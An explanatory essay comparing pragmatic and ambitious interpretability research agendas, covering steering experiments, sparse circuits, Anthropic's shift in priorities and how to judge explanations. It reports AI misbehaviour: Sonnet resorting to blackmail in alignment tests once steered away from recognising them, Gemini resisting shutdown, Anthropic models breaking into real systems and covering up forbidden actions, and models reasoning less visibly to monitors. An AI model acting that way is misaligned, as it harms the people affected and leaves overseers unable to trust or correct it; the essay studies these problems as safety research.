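The result gave Anthropic a good reason to distrust the 0%. It is weaker evidence that Sonnet behaved well because it recognised the tests. Two prompts usually differ in more than one way, so the vector may contain more than the idea of a test. Suppose v = r + c, where r represents recognising a test and c represents caution. Subtracting v removes both, and the loss of caution could cause misbehaviour even in a model that would have behaved well in real use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises a similar possibility, that the vector contains concepts related to misalignment, and describes it as doubtful in this case but important to check.

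Several other vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail, one of the behaviours the tests look for. Perhaps the model still recognised the tests and had only stopped saying so, or perhaps the vectors that did increase blackmail had some additional effect. Further experiments could help separate the two explanations of the 8%:

| Experiment | If recognising tests had kept Sonnet well behaved | If the vector itself causes misbehaviour |
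|---|---|---|
| Steer the model in situations it already takes to be real | Little change | More misbehaviour |
| Make vectors from many differently worded pairs of prompts | More misbehaviour whenever recognition falls | Results depend on the wording |
| Make the tests more realistic, without steering | More misbehaviour | Little change |

The last experiment doesn't use the vector, but it is hard to carry out because models can often tell when another language model wrote a test. Researchers would also need to measure whether the model recognizes a test without saying so, and choose the vectors in advance.

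The 8% comes from tests that put the model in unusual situations, so it does not estimate how often Sonnet misbehaves with real users. DeepMind's team calls current alignment tests "highly contrived and confounded". The figure could also be too low, because steering only partly suppressed the recognition, or too high, because of side effects. The team counts the project as useful work with a model's internals, but not as interpretability, because it aimed mainly to control the model.

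### The case for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published four days after DeepMind's post, argues that researchers should still try to understand networks fully. A member of OpenAI's interpretability team wrote it in a personal capacity.

One reason is that competing explanations may fit the same behaviour. A model with good aims and a model that hides bad ones may give the same answers in every test. The author compares behavioural experiments to finding a fault in a program by printing a few values at a time. A debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the running program, can expose several wrong assumptions at once.

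The other reason is that AGI will probably be very different from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working than someone who knows only that it worked on the last model.

DeepMind's team worries that ambitious research lacks good feedback, but the author thinks two kinds of measurement can provide it. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with ones predicted from its written explanation, or test a circuit with causal scrubbing, and in both cases check whether the model still performs as well. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests. The author sees this as plenty of room for progress, but researchers can't compare methods that all score zero, so they have to use weaker tests for now. The author adds that stricter tests produce less impressive results, which are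 harder to publish, and wants the field to reward rigour more.

OpenAI's research on sparse circuits is the author's main evidence of progress. GPT-2's indirect-object circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. The newer sparse circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

They also passed a somewhat stricter ablation test. The indirect-object study used averages over similar sentences, which kept whatever those sentences had in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. OpenAI's researchers used averages over all kinds of training text, which removed much of this shared information.

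However, they trained new models to have sparse connections, so the comparison with GPT-2 is not fair. The circuits they selected were also much easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons from the same models. The author accepts that the method can't scale to the most capable models, but hopes it could produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, which might teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

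### Where the two positions conflict

The two posts start from different premises:

| | Pragmatic | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| When research should pay off | Within about 10 years, and preferably within 2 to 5 | No deadline, because the possible payoff is very large |
| What future AI will be like | The first dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models | AGI will probably be very different |
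| How to measure progress | Success on a task, compared with simple methods | Increasingly strict tests of features and circuits |
| What to study | Mainly the most capable current models | Small models too, if researchers can understand them rigorously |

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. DeepMind's team wants complete reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among several, and says it would welcome a complicated method that did better on an important task. The ambitious post also supports good measurements. The two sides disagree about whether a more faithful circuit is progress in itself. DeepMind's team counts it as progress only if it leads to success at something else.

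That standard could reject research whose use nobody can foresee. One commenter on DeepMind's post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict, before developing their theories, how those theories would change the world. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much to do. But they think interpretability already has too much undirected research, because researchers enjoy it. The team suggests exploring freely for about two weeks, then looking for a task that could confirm the findings.

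*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that comparing every method with simple ones selects for methods that win the comparison, whether or not they produce understanding. The objection has some merit, but the alternative is to trust researchers' own sense that they understand, which had misled them about saliency maps.

A more serious weakness of practical tasks is that researchers mostly build them around known problems. As testingthewaters points out, one original hope for mechanistic interpretability was to anticipate problems in models that nobody had built yet. A method that finds known faults in today's models may or may not anticipate new ones in future models.

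The ambitious position faces a problem of scale. A commenter on that post argued that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a complete answer to one question requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. This is also difficult in practice because some parts of a network can compensate when others are ablated. The commenter asked what makes the research ambitious rather than pragmatic if researchers settle for partial explanations that are merely more robust. The author could reply that more robust explanations are still valuable, but then the two sides differ mainly in how they divide their time.

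### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had also aimed for a full account of how networks work. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the previous year the team had shifted substantially towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalize.

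Lindsey says Anthropic needs to know why its models misbehave, catch misbehaviour as it happens, and predict how training will affect a model. Some of its models have broken into real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigations of such incidents often depend on knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time.

Another reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This complicates DeepMind's advice to try simple methods first. Reading the reasoning was enough to explain why Gemini resisted shutdown in 2025, but it might not be enough for a model that does more of its reasoning internally.

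According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that do this, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

An unreliable monitor can still be useful as a second check. Suppose one monitor reads a model's outputs and misses 10% of incidents, and another reads its activations and misses 40%. Together they miss 4% if their errors are independent, but 10% if the second monitor misses every incident that the first one misses.

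Anthropic's change of direction is evidence that full understanding is harder than its researchers had hoped, but doesn't show that it is impossible. The company also has urgent problems to deal with, which would be a reason to change priorities even if the long-term research were going well.

### Useful explanations and true ones

A method can succeed in practice without providing a true explanation. DeepMind's team notes that some solutions to the 2025 hidden-objective game amounted to a sophisticated text search, because the data included the documents used to train the model. One way to check for this is to remove those documents, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in some of their tests.

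People's own reports that a method is useful are even weaker evidence. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said the methods had helped significantly, and another 11 said moderately. But 15 said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem, and 8 had either not tested whether explanations were faithful or had assumed they were.

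A true explanation can also be useless for a particular task. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that an explanation may be faithful but too coarse to help anyone. It may also be accurate and detailed but perform worse than a method with better information. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons, chosen partly by their written descriptions, to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is a good reason to use a classifier when labels are available, but it doesn't make the neurons' descriptions false, since the neurons had no labels to learn from.

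Researchers could test whether an explanation helps because it is true by giving one group of auditors the real explanations and another group explanations of the same length and style from a different model. If both groups find the fault equally often, the content of the explanations made no difference. Researchers could test whether an apparently useless explanation is true by comparing the accuracy of its predictions about new inputs and interventions outside the original task with that of a null baseline.

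How researchers found an explanation matters too. In another project that DeepMind's team supervised, researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features that seemed to show whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features made the model invent answers or say "I don't know" to easy questions. Many vectors could disrupt a model's answers this way, but the search that found these features did not involve refusals. The steering result is therefore better evidence for the explanation than it would be if the researchers had trained a vector to produce refusals.

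Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The models did worse on questions about it, as intended, but most of the methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who looked only at the test score could release such a model believing the knowledge was gone.
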